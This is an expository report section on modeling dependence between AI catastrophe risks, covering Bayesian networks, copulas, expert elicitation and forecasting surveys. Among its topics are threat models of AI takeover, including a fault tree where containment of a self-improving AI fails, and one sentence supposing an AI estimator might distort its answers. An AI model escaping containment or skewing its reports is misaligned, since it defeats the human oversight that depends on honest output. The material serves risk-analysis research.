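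STPA therefore cannot supply the missing estimates of link strength, and Leveson would not expect it to, because she regards the probabilities as unknowable. Her view seems too pessimistic for some links. A developer can time its own alerts, approvals and shutdowns and measure how often one agent copies another, although it has no comparable way to measure how often a blackout leads to a war.

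## Building a joint model with Bayesian networks and copulas

A shared driver and a cascade can make events coincide equally often, so a joint model has to represent what influences what as well as how often events occur together. A Bayesian network does both with a diagram without loops, whose arrows show which variables influence which, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Judea Pearl developed these networks and later added do-calculus, a set of rules for predicting the effects of interventions. Jackson and colleagues see both the networks and do-calculus as useful for AI risk, but warn that large networks need many numbers and a lot of computation.

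To build a network, an analyst defines the outcomes and the period, chooses the drivers, draws the arrows, fills in the tables, computes the probabilities and tries out interventions. The example below has two drivers and three pathways, and all its figures are invented.

### Outcomes and drivers

The example covers ten years and three outcomes. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' instructions kill at least a million people or permanently escape human authority. Power concentration means a small group uses AI under its command to gain lasting control of a major state. Misuse means people use AI to kill at least a million others without gaining such control. If the AI disobeyed, the event counts as loss of control, no matter who benefits. Each event therefore counts as only one outcome, although two separate catastrophes can still happen in the same decade.

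Definitions like these can change the result. Barrett and Baum (2016) assume in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* that losing control of the future would not by itself be a catastrophe for humanity, though they do not endorse that view. An AI that took permanent control and harmed nobody would count as a catastrophe in the example but not in their model. The analyst also has to decide whether to count all catastrophes of a given kind or only those that AI adds. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, cyber incidents, military errors and infrastructure failures happen without advanced AI.

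A driver belongs in the network if it affects at least two pathways and its future state is uncertain. The example uses two drivers, a race between developers and a capability jump. Each needs a definition that lets an observer check afterwards whether it occurred. A race might mean that the two leading developers stay within six months of each other without an agreed limit, and a jump might mean that progress on a chosen index doubles within a year.

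Giving each driver a single state for a whole decade is crude. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-year period for its networks, which makes it more reasonable to leave out changes over time. A serious ten-year model would probably need a time-sliced network and many more numbers.

### Arrows and tables

One arrow runs from the race to the jump, because competition attracts money and computing power. Others run from both drivers to all three pathways. Writing R for the race, J for the jump, M for misuse, L for loss of control and C for power concentration, the probability of any combination is a product with one factor for each variable:

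P(R, J, M, L, C) = P(R) × P(J given R) × P(M given R, J) × P(L given R, J) × P(C given R, J)

Leaving out arrows between the pathways also assumes that they are independent once the state of both drivers is known. This rules out cascades, such as an attack that leads frightened voters to accept emergency rule. An arrow from misuse to power concentration would allow for this cascade, but the table for power concentration would then need eight rows instead of four.

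Suppose that a race has a probability of 50%, and that a jump has a probability of 40% with a race and 20% without one. The pathways have these probabilities:

| State of the drivers | Probability of the state | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and jump | 20% | 10% | 15% | 5% | 27.3% |
| Race only | 30% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 6.9% |
| Jump only | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% | 18.8% |
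| Neither | 40% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4.0% |
| Average over the states | | 3.8% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

The analyst must supply 15 numbers: one for the race, two for the jump and four for each pathway. Without the structure, five yes-or-no variables would need 31. But a pathway's table doubles with each additional driver, so one with five drivers needs 32 rows.

Modelers often shorten such tables with a noisy OR gate, which treats each driver as a separate chance to cause the outcome. If driver *j* causes it with probability pⱼ when present, and something outside the model causes it with probability p₀ (the "leak"), then

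P(outcome) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × the product of (1 − pⱼ) over the drivers that are present

Five drivers then need six numbers instead of 32. However, the formula underestimates the risk when drivers make each other worse. Fitted to the last three rows of the misuse column, it gives misuse a probability of 6.9% when a race and a jump coincide. The example has 10%, because a hurried developer with a much more capable model may be in more danger than one would expect from the two problems separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also set the leak to zero for simplicity, which assumes that their scenarios contain every route to the outcome.

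### What the network adds to the total

Averaged over the four states, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 11.0%. Using only the three average probabilities and assuming independence gives 11.3%, so correcting this total by 0.3 percentage points is a small gain for the work of building the network. The relative change is larger for the probability of two or more catastrophes, which rises from 0.44% under independence to 0.70% in the network.

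In the network, a race and a jump coincide in only a fifth of cases, but those cases account for half of the total probability of catastrophe.

An analyst can also reason backwards. News of a misuse catastrophe would raise the probability that a race is under way from 50% to 76%, and the probability of a jump from 30% to 66%. The probability of loss of control would rise from 4.8% to 9.4%, and that of power concentration from 3.1% to 4.4%. The probability of loss of control would rise more because the states that make misuse likely are also the ones where loss of control is most likely.

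### Comparing interventions

The main benefit of the network is that it puts measures against drivers and measures against pathways on one scale.

| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 4.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |
| Remove misuse entirely | 0 | 4.8% | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| Remove loss of control entirely | 3.8% | 0 | 3.1% | 6.7% |
| End the race | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
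| Prevent the jump | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% |

Ending the race lowers total risk more than eliminating misuse does, even though it makes power concentration more likely. A list of three pathways has no row for the race, so its readers could not make this comparison or see the side effect.

The results scale proportionally, so the table can also be used to compare measures more modest than eliminating misuse, which nobody can do, or ending a race, which few people could. A treaty with a 30% chance of ending the race would cut the total by 1.2 points, about as much as a safeguard that prevented 37% of misuse catastrophes. If the safeguard takes a tenth as much political effort, it is the better choice.

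An intervention has to be calculated differently from an observation. If the analyst learns that no jump occurred, the total probability of catastrophe falls to 5.2%, partly because the absence of a jump is evidence that there was no race. If a government prevents the jump, the total falls only to 5.4%, because blocking a jump does not end a race. Pearl writes the two cases as P(catastrophe | no jump) and P(catastrophe | do(no jump)). To compute the second, the analyst deletes the arrow into the jump node, sets that node to "no jump" and leaves everything upstream unchanged.

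The direction of the arrows therefore matters, and data on how often the two drivers coincide can't determine it. Suppose that a jump causes the race, because rivals rush to catch up, instead of the race causing a jump. An analyst could choose tables for this version that give every combination of events the same probability as before. But ending the race would no longer make a jump less likely, so the total would fall only to 8.4% instead of 6.9%. Removing misuse would then lower the total more than ending the race would. Reversing one disputed arrow changes this result by 1.5 points, five times as much as correcting for dependence changed the total. Each driver probably influences the other, and representing that would require a time-sliced network.

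Changing a single entry in the tables can also reverse a ranking. If a jump without a race gave power concentration a probability of 20% instead of 10%, ending the race would leave a total of 8.7%, and removing misuse would leave 8.6%. An analyst should check for such reversals by varying each uncertain number, and report a ranking only if it stays the same.

The comparison also counts every catastrophe equally. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against substituting the probability of a catastrophe for expected loss, which depends on how much harm each combination of events does. In the example, suppose that losses add up and that misuse and loss of control are equally bad. If power concentration is more than 2.4 times as bad as either, removing misuse reduces the expected loss more than ending the race does. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore choose different policies if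 they disagree about how bad each catastrophe would be.

### Copulas

Sometimes an analyst knows that two losses tend to be large together but can't identify the cause. Copulas are designed for this case. A copula is a function that joins separate marginal probabilities into a joint distribution with a chosen form of dependence. By a theorem of the mathematician Abe Sklar, any joint distribution of two quantities can be written as

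P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where F and G are the marginal distributions and C is the copula. F(x) is the share of cases in which X is no larger than x, so the copula deals only in ranks. If C(u, v) = u × v, the two quantities are independent. If C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, they rise and fall in perfect step, which is one of the Fréchet bounds. Most copulas lie somewhere between.

The Gaussian copula is the most familiar choice. It gives each quantity a score from a bell curve, correlates the scores, and converts them to ranks. An event with a 5% probability happens when its score is in the top 5%.

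The danger is that bell-curve scores become nearly independent at the extremes. Statisticians measure this with tail dependence, which is the limit of

P(Y is in its worst fraction q, given that X is in its worst fraction q)

as q shrinks towards zero. For a Gaussian copula the limit is zero, however strong the correlation, unless the scores are perfectly correlated. The *t* copula behaves differently because it multiplies all the scores by the same random factor, which is occasionally very large. That factor works like a rare shock that affects everything at once. The table compares the two, with a correlation of 0.5 between the scores and four degrees of freedom (a setting that makes large shocks fairly common).

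| Worst fraction considered | P(second is in its worst fraction, given the first is): independent | Gaussian copula | *t* copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

An analyst who checked only whether two losses tend to be above average together could not distinguish the Gaussian copula from the *t* copula. But the Gaussian copula makes two one-in-a-thousand losses about a fifth as likely to occur together as the *t* copula does. This matters for AI because analysts have to extrapolate to catastrophes from data that will mostly come from ordinary years and small incidents.

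The choice of copula family matters less for yes-or-no events whose joint probability the analyst already knows. For two such events, the copula only has to supply one number, the probability that both happen. With three or more events, copulas that give the same probability for every pair can still give different probabilities that all the events happen.

*t* copulas also assume the same dependence among unusually good outcomes as among unusually bad ones. The Gumbel copula links extreme values only at the high end, and the Clayton copula only at the low end. Both are Archimedean copulas.

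*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) recommends that insurers of AI services use Gaussian, *t* or Archimedean copulas to model losses such as those from a single model failure that leads to claims under many contracts at once. It says all three induce tail dependence, which is not strictly true of the Gaussian. More importantly, it notes that no record of AI catastrophes is long enough to fit tail dependence directly, so insurers would have to calibrate it with data on cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model updates.

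Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, applies a Gaussian copula to an invented logistics company with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. AI usually performs better than the process it replaces, but each AI stage has a small chance of failing badly. When AI runs all three stages, the loss that is exceeded only 5% of the time falls from 42.8 to 30.6 in arbitrary units, which on its own would favor using AI. But the average loss in the worst 5% of cases rises from 50.5 to 63.1.

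Perrier also models the company as a Markov chain, in which each stage can be working, in minor failure or in major failure, and the next state depends only on the present one. In that version AI makes both measures worse, raising one from 91 to 167 and the other from 130 to 211. The two versions use different inputs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but it shows how much the results can depend on choices that aren't visible in the headline result. The rare disasters in the copula version also come from the individual stages. A Gaussian copula would poorly represent a single software fault that ruins all three stages together.

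Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that a Bayesian network's causal structure is a strong assumption that is hard to validate fully, while the right copula can be difficult to select. Because a copula makes no claim about causes, it is convenient when they are unknown, but it can't predict what would happen if a government ended a race. An analyst could fit a copula that reproduced the 11.0% exactly and still be unable to calculate the 6.9% from it. It therefore seems sensible to use arrows in the network for every cause that someone can name, and a copula only for the remaining dependence.

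### Models of a single kind of catastrophe

Barrett and Baum's model, ASI-PATH, covers in detail one pathway in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and causes a catastrophe. The model is a fault tree with six conditions under AND gates, so all six must hold: superintelligence is possible by this route, someone builds the initial AI, containment fails, people fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI does not adopt safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it.

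Barrett and Baum attach an influence diagram to this tree, which is a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions. The decisions include review boards for risky research, more safety research, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. The diagram can also show side effects. For example, enhancing human abilities might help people keep up with AI, but enhanced people might also build unsafe AI. Barrett and Baum left out all probabilities because too many were highly uncertain, so the model doesn't yet include any assumptions about independence. Anyone who adds probabilities will have to make each of the six conditional on the others.

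The most developed numbers come from SaferAI, a French organization that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built a separate Bayesian network for each of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each network estimates a year's damage from four factors:

expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

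An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, from getting into the system to doing the damage. The root of the network is the hardest task that the attackers' AI can solve on a standard test of hacking skill. That score is a shared driver of the other factors. In seven of the nine networks, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The increase was larger for an imagined AI that could solve every task in the tests. That imagined AI is probably the better guide to late 2026, given how easily Astra broke into a hardened network. The report advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

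The networks leave out some connections. Each step depends on the test score and the step before it, but not on earlier ones. This is enough to calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds, but not, for example, the chance that one step succeeds given that another did. The networks also don't link the number of attackers to the success rate once the test score is known, although a higher success rate should attract more attackers. Suppose there are either 100 attackers with a 10% success rate or 300 with a 30% rate, and the two cases are equally likely. If each attacker makes one attempt, the average number of successes is 50, but treating the two factors as independent gives 40.

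SaferAI's simulations do carefully account for one kind of dependence, which arises because an expert who is pessimistic about one step of an attack is often pessimistic about the others. Each run takes all its factors from the same expert. If one expert gives three steps a 20% chance each and another gives them 80%, an attack succeeds 26% of the time on average. Averaging the experts' answers before multiplying would give 12.5%.

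SaferAI has tested its method extensively only on cyberattacks, but also intends it for biological and other weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Murray, Barrett and colleagues do not claim it works for diffuse harms that build up through cascades. They also say it probably understates the total when rare losses are enormous, and they would model such losses separately.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes Bayesian networks for cyber risk. Its example covers phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks someone into opening a link or revealing a password. The nodes include the AI's command of language and the filtering of emails, and the outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious message. The example is a sketch without a complete set of numbers, but some of the evidence in the paper shows why the arrows between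 nodes are useful.

In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an AI wrote and targeted automatically. An AI detector caught about 97% of phishing messages. If clicking and evading the detector were independent, multiplying 54% by the 2.75% of messages the detector missed would mean that about 1.5% of messages get past it and fool someone. But a better-written message may be more likely to do both. Suppose, as an illustration, that half of the messages are crude, with a 30% click rate and a 0.5% chance of evading the detector, and half are polished, with a 78% click rate and a 5% chance. The averages are the same, but 2.0% of messages now succeed. A Bayesian network would represent this dependence with arrows from language skill to both clicking and filtering.

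Checking such a network is difficult when the outcome has never happened. Jackson, Raman and colleagues propose borrowing tests from psychology. Reviewers would ask whether the arrows match established accounts of how attacks unfold, whether an important variable is missing, and whether the network, given only earlier data, would have predicted later incidents. Predicting small incidents would be reassuring, but it would not test the table rows that apply only to catastrophes.

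### Does any model join the categories?

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project comes closest in structure. It maps how disagreements about advanced AI bear on several kinds of existential catastrophe. In one group of outcomes, a single AI project or coalition gains a decisive advantage, and then either its AI or the people in charge of it cause a disaster. In another, nobody gains such an advantage, and humanity loses out as AI systems pursue flawed goals, seize power together or intensify human competition. The two groups therefore do not overlap.

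Several causes in the map affect more than one outcome. Faster progress leaves less time to correct a misbehaving AI and widens the leading project's advantage. The race and the jump in the example have the same structure on a much smaller scale. The model was preliminary, and the team still planned to ask experts for the figures. They also admitted that its logic was too binary, since it left out recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds in which only some AIs are safe.

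*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of harms. Assessors use its framework to examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to the outside world, and to trace how each could harm society. They assign every risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. Within one scenario, the method multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows.

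Like an event tree, such a chain can represent dependence within one scenario but not between scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider correlation among the ways a harm can spread, and suggest adding Bayesian networks later for pathways that overlap. Wide probability bands also limit how precise any joint estimate can be. If three catastrophes each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of at least one could be anywhere from 1% to 30%, and the probability of all three could be from 0 to 10%.

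| Model | Catastrophes covered | What it connects | What it leaves unconnected | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | Takeover by a self-improving AI | Causes and interventions on one pathway | Other pathways | None |
| MTAIR | Takeover, gradual loss of control, some misuse | Several outcomes through shared causes | Recovery, mixtures of safe and unsafe AI | Planned |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Any harm to society that assessors identify | Steps within a scenario | Overlapping scenarios, so far | Bands for each risk |
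| Murray and colleagues | Nine kinds of cyberattack | Attack steps and AI skill | Number of attackers and success rate at a given skill | Yes |
| Perrier | Losses at an invented company | Stages of one process | Joint extremes, in the copula version | Invented |
| Jackson and colleagues | Phishing | Attack and defence | Other kinds of risk | Illustrative |

None of these models gives numerical probabilities for combinations of different kinds of catastrophe. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tend to focus on one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and that work on quantifying risk tends to overlook dependence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes risk modeling for frontier AI as nascent compared with other safety-critical fields. A company or government may have an unpublished numerical model that covers several categories,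 and a lesser-known public one may also exist.

An analyst could combine the existing pieces by giving SaferAI's nine networks a common score for AI skill and adding a race as a cause of that score. Networks for biological weapons and loss of control could share these two drivers, with rough ranges where nobody can defend a more precise figure. The analyst would first need a common unit for the outcomes, because SaferAI measures damage in dollars and a permanent loss of human control has no agreed dollar value.

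## Where the probabilities and correlations come from

The example network used invented figures, but a real one needs evidence. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic modeling and AI governance discussed what evidence exists. Benchmarks can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will use that ability to do harm. Selective reporting skews incident records, which rarely specify what the AI contributed. These records also increasingly lack a baseline, because once most attackers use AI, nobody can observe how well they would have done without it. The remaining source is expert judgment, which is slow and expensive to collect, and experts struggle when they have no data to start from.

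These sources say more about the probability of one event than about the dependence between two.

### The price of each correlation

Going from ten quantities to twenty raises the number of possible correlations from 45 to 190, because *n* quantities form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. These correlations also constrain one another. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and B and C do too, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. Experts who estimate 45 correlations one at a time can easily produce a set that no joint distribution could have.

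A network cuts the number of inputs by leaving out arrows. Ten yes-or-no variables need 1,023 numbers with no restrictions, but at most 35 if none has more than two direct causes. If ten pathways depend only on a single two-state driver, the model needs 21 numbers, one for the driver and two for each pathway, and these determine all 45 correlations between pathways. But the reduction soon disappears if the analyst keeps adding causes, because each one doubles the probability table of the variable it affects.

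Jackson and colleagues find the usual assumption of independence especially implausible for an AI model's skills, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. But they warn that modeling dependence can introduce parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modeling it.

How much that matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. If the 5% probability for each of the five pathways could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe, assuming independence, ranges from 9.6% to 41%. The shared driver only moved that chance from 22.6% to 17.8%, so an analyst with limited time should work on the individual probabilities. Beta matters more for safeguards. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a 0.1% chance that all three fail. That is below the 0.3% to 5% range produced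 by betas from 0.02 to 0.5, so leaving beta out would hide the uncertainty without reducing it.

Workshop participants largely agreed that the field will need several models. Different decisions need different ones. A model used to test whether a risk has crossed a legal threshold should err on the high side, because any scenario it omits makes the total too low. A model for choosing between safeguards only has to rank them correctly. Comparing models also reveals which assumptions matter. In the example network, reversing the arrow between the race and the capability jump changed which measure looked best, and two teams that had drawn the arrow differently would have discovered this by comparing results.

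Weather forecasters weight each model by how well it has predicted the weather so far. Nobody can do that for models of AI catastrophe. Agreement between these models is also weak evidence if they all assume independence.

### Asking people about dependence

Correlation coefficients are hard to estimate by intuition, and for rare events they can mislead. Two events with probabilities of 1% and 10% can't have a correlation above about 0.30, even if the rarer one never happens without the other. It is easier to ask for a conditional probability, such as the chance of losing control of AI this decade if criminals have already used it to cause a catastrophe.

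For quantities such as financial losses, an analyst can ask: if losses from hacking turn out above your middle estimate, how likely is it that losses from manipulation will be above theirs? An answer of 50% means no dependence on this measure. Under a Gaussian copula, an answer of *q* corresponds to

correlation = sin(π × (q − ½))

so an answer of two thirds gives a correlation of 0.5, though it can't settle how strong the dependence is at the extremes.

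A third approach is to ask how much one event would change a forecast of another. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for a warning sign, a coherent forecaster must satisfy

P(U) ≥ P(C) × P(U given C)

Someone who gives extinction a 1% probability, a warning sign 20%, and extinction after the sign 10% has contradicted themselves, because the sign followed by extinction already has a 2% probability. The same arithmetic limits how much a likely sign can raise the risk, so a sign with a 50% probability can at most double it.

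In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built this check into a survey on human extinction from AI by 2100. The team, mostly from the Forecasting Research Institute, interviewed 21 AI and existential risk experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts). Each interviewee named events that would change their estimate of the risk. The team turned these into 75 questions with clear rules for deciding the answer, and asked eight superforecasters and eleven experts about a selection of them. On average, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%. The table shows the average factor by which each of four events would multiply a person's estimate.

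| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet (by 2030) | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Specialists judge that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap (by 2030) | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| A developer has to shut down a costly AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| No AI is both highly capable and apparently aligned (by 2070) | 0.8 | 1.5 |

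The averages hide a lot of disagreement. One superforecaster raised the risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, which accounts for nearly all of the 13.4. The others' factors averaged about 1. In the last row, the two groups moved in opposite directions. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a lack of aligned AI as a sign that nobody had built advanced AI. When people picture such different worlds, asking for more precise numbers won't help much. *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests putting one's own probabilities into another person's model, which would help show whether a disagreement is about the model's structure or the numbers.

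### Seven forecasters and sixteen futures

The institute then elicited a complete joint distribution for five events, which is more than most elicitation does. It took the first three events in the table and added a fourth, in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the world responds ineffectively. Seven superforecasters gave a probability for each of the sixteen combinations of these four events, and a probability of extinction, the fifth event, given each combination. This required 31 independent numbers from each forecaster.

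The superforecasters would on average multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 10.7 if all four events happened and by 0.3 if none did. Multiplying the separate factors from the earlier survey gives more than 1,400, which would push a risk of 0.25% above 100%. Outliers inflate that product, but the events are also partly evidence of the same thing, so each raises the estimate less once the others have happened.

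The combination of feasible pathogens and mass deaths had a probability of only 2.8%, and the risk of extinction in that case was 6.2%. It accounts for nearly a fifth of the total risk. However, the researchers averaged the probabilities of the combinations separately from the risks within them, so the results don't reflect any tendency for people who think a combination is likely to also think it is dangerous.

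The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk also rose, from 0.25% to 0.94%. Two of them raised theirs substantially, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether these forecasters were reacting to news or to the exercise of thinking through the combinations. If it was the exercise, their first answers may have resembled those of the expert who pictured a calm year.

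This study is small, with four to six experts answering each question, and it found no statistically significant differences in how informative the questions were. It shows that people can complete a conditional forecasting task and that their answers may change when they do, but it cannot show that the forecasts are accurate.

### Dividing up a catastrophe

Another approach is to assume that the catastrophe has happened and ask what caused it. In August 2020, 75 of 135 invited AI safety and governance researchers did this for an existential catastrophe due to AI, dividing the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The five scenarios were war, misuse, a takeover by one superintelligent AI, a failure of many influence-seeking AIs, and a partial loss of human influence to AIs that pursue easily measured goals.

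The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other". Although the medians were similar, hardly any respondents thought the scenarios were about equally likely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 96% of respondents gave at least one scenario 10% or less. Respondents were also not confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

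Answers like these are useful for dividing a total risk among scenarios. If the overall risk were 10%, the mean answers would give each of the five named scenarios between 1.5% and 1.8%. In competing-risks terms, these are crude probabilities, so an analyst can add them. But the format hides dependence because it assigns each catastrophe to a single scenario, so it cannot show whether preventing a war would also make misuse less likely or merely leave more time for it. The large share for "other" is also a reason to doubt any network whose leak is zero.

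### One survey, four totals

How an analyst combines people's answers can matter as much as the answers themselves. In a later survey, 42 readers of online forums that discuss AI risk estimated the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's chain for catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. A calculation that ignored their disagreements gave a risk of 18.7%. The analyst who ran the survey then simulated 5,000 chains, drawing the probability of each step from a randomly chosen respondent, and reported a headline risk of 1.6%.

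Because no probability exceeds 100%, one low answer anywhere in a chain makes the whole product small, however high the others are. About half of the simulated chains therefore had a risk below 3%. The analyst concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world, with a small chance that we live in one where the risk is very high.

Critics objected that drawing the answer for each step from a different person assumes that someone's view of one step is unrelated to their view of the next. The simulated chains therefore mix the answers of optimists and pessimists, which SaferAI's method avoids.

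The headline also depends on the type of average. The analyst used the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies *n* people's odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. In reply to a critic, the analyst recalculated the risk with each respondent's answers kept together:

| | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
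| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the simple average, so independence matters. The type of average matters more.

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable way to pool forecasters' opinions on a single question, but a poor guide to decisions when the figures represent different worlds we might be in. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. An analyst who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should therefore use a figure near 17%.

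The analyst checked for correlations between the answers and found more than chance would produce, mostly involving the question of how hard alignment is. The analyst thought they were too weak to overturn the conclusion. That judgment is fair for the geometric mean, which falls only from 2.3% to 1.6%, but not for the simple average.

If the same people had estimated Soares's hurdles to survival instead, mixing their answers would have raised the risk.

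### When forecasters are wrong together

Averaging many forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel, but shared errors remain. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, ten people are worth 3.6 independent ones, and no number of people is worth more than 5.

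Using AI models in place of scarce experts adds little independent judgment, because the models' errors are highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. By the formula for effective sample size, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be worth 1.3. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

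The models may have seen some of the answers in training, but leaving out the questions where this seemed likely barely changed the result. A bigger problem is that the study measured error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who say 50% to every question have identical errors by this measure, even if they share no bias and the questions are as unpredictable as coin tosses. So 0.77 partly reflects questions that were hard for everyone, much as difficult exam questions inflated the agreement between language models. The result still shows that a second model adds little to the first, but it doesn't show that the models have the same flaws. These models are also several generations old, and newer ones may differ.

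Spiro found no clear sign that the models' biases had spread to Metaculus's human forecasters. The test could easily have missed a small effect, and these forecasters had little reason to copy the models, which were much less accurate.

Human experts can share errors too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many skilled machine learning researchers had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas were the least worried. Unfamiliarity may lead people to underestimate the risk, or worried people may be more likely to study it. Either way, a survey's result depends on whom its organizers recruit. McCaslin and colleagues recruited their experts through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 gave extinction a probability above 10%.

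A single misjudgment can make the probability estimates for several pathways wrong in the same direction. Suppose an analyst adds the estimated probabilities of five pathways, each of which is typically wrong by 2 percentage points. The sum is typically wrong by about 4.5 points if the errors are independent, but by 10 if they all come from the same misjudgment of AI progress.

Some workshop participants hoped that AI models imitating experts could make elicitation cheaper. Jackson and colleagues describe promising results, including AI estimates that correlate closely with human ones. They also warn of circularity, because the models producing the estimates are the same kind of system as those being assessed, and a more capable model might have an incentive to distort its answers. Imitating experts is hard even for people who know them. In a study by McCaslin and colleagues, people familiar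 with the worried experts predicted which questions those experts would find most informative. For questions about 2030, the predictions were misleading. The experts ranked second a question picked at random from those that their colleagues and superforecasters had ranked low.

### Checks without a catastrophe

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to check a model against, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest several partial checks instead.

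Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when the inputs change. In the example network with two drivers, the total risk was 11.0%. Doubling the probability of power concentration in a race without a capability jump would add only 0.3 percentage points, so there is little reason to debate that estimate. Doubling the probability of losing control when a race and a jump coincide would add 2.6 points, the largest increase from doubling any single entry in the pathway tables. But changing one input at a time misses the effect of shared errors. If every pathway entry is half what it should be, the true total is 20.6%.

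A related check uses Shapley values, which measure an input's importance by averaging its effect over every order in which an analyst could change the inputs. If the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is stable, though it could still be wrong, particularly if the experts share a mistake.

Precursor events, which are smaller incidents or sequences that stopped partway, provide real-world evidence, but detecting dependence takes a lot of data. For the imaginary developer, misuse and escape overlap 2.8% of the time, compared with the 1.6% expected under independence. Even if both marginal probabilities were known exactly, it would take about 800 developer-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference (in a one-sided test at the 5% level). Types of incident that happen more often would require fewer years of data, if companies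 reported them. However, near misses in AI are poorly documented, and sources often disagree about how much damage an incident caused. Small incidents may also be less dependent on one another than catastrophes are.

Researchers can test parts of a risk model by experiment. In an uplift study, some novices attempt a task, such as hacking, with an AI model's help, and others attempt it without. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing the results with the risk model's estimate before using them to update it. Such a study measures how much AI raises the chance of success, but not how many people would try. To measure dependence, an experiment has to record two outcomes for the same case. For phishing, researchers could run each message through a detector and also record whether its recipient clicked, instead of taking the two rates from separate experiments.

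Conditional forecasts offer another test. Many of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions resolve by 2030, and the institute suggests checking then whether forecasters revise their extinction estimates as they predicted. If a forecaster said a warning sign would double the risk but leaves their estimate unchanged when it appears, their conditional probability deserves little trust.

Workshop participants also wanted modelers to record the assumptions and evidence behind every number. They generally favored updating a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI, rather than only at fixed dates.

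## Why fault trees fail against opponents who adapt

An estimate of an attack's likelihood can become wrong as soon as a defender acts on it, because an attacker who finds one route blocked can take another. An adaptive adversary is an opponent who observes the defences and changes course in response. A pump, by contrast, fails about as often whether or not engineers have just replaced the valve beside it.

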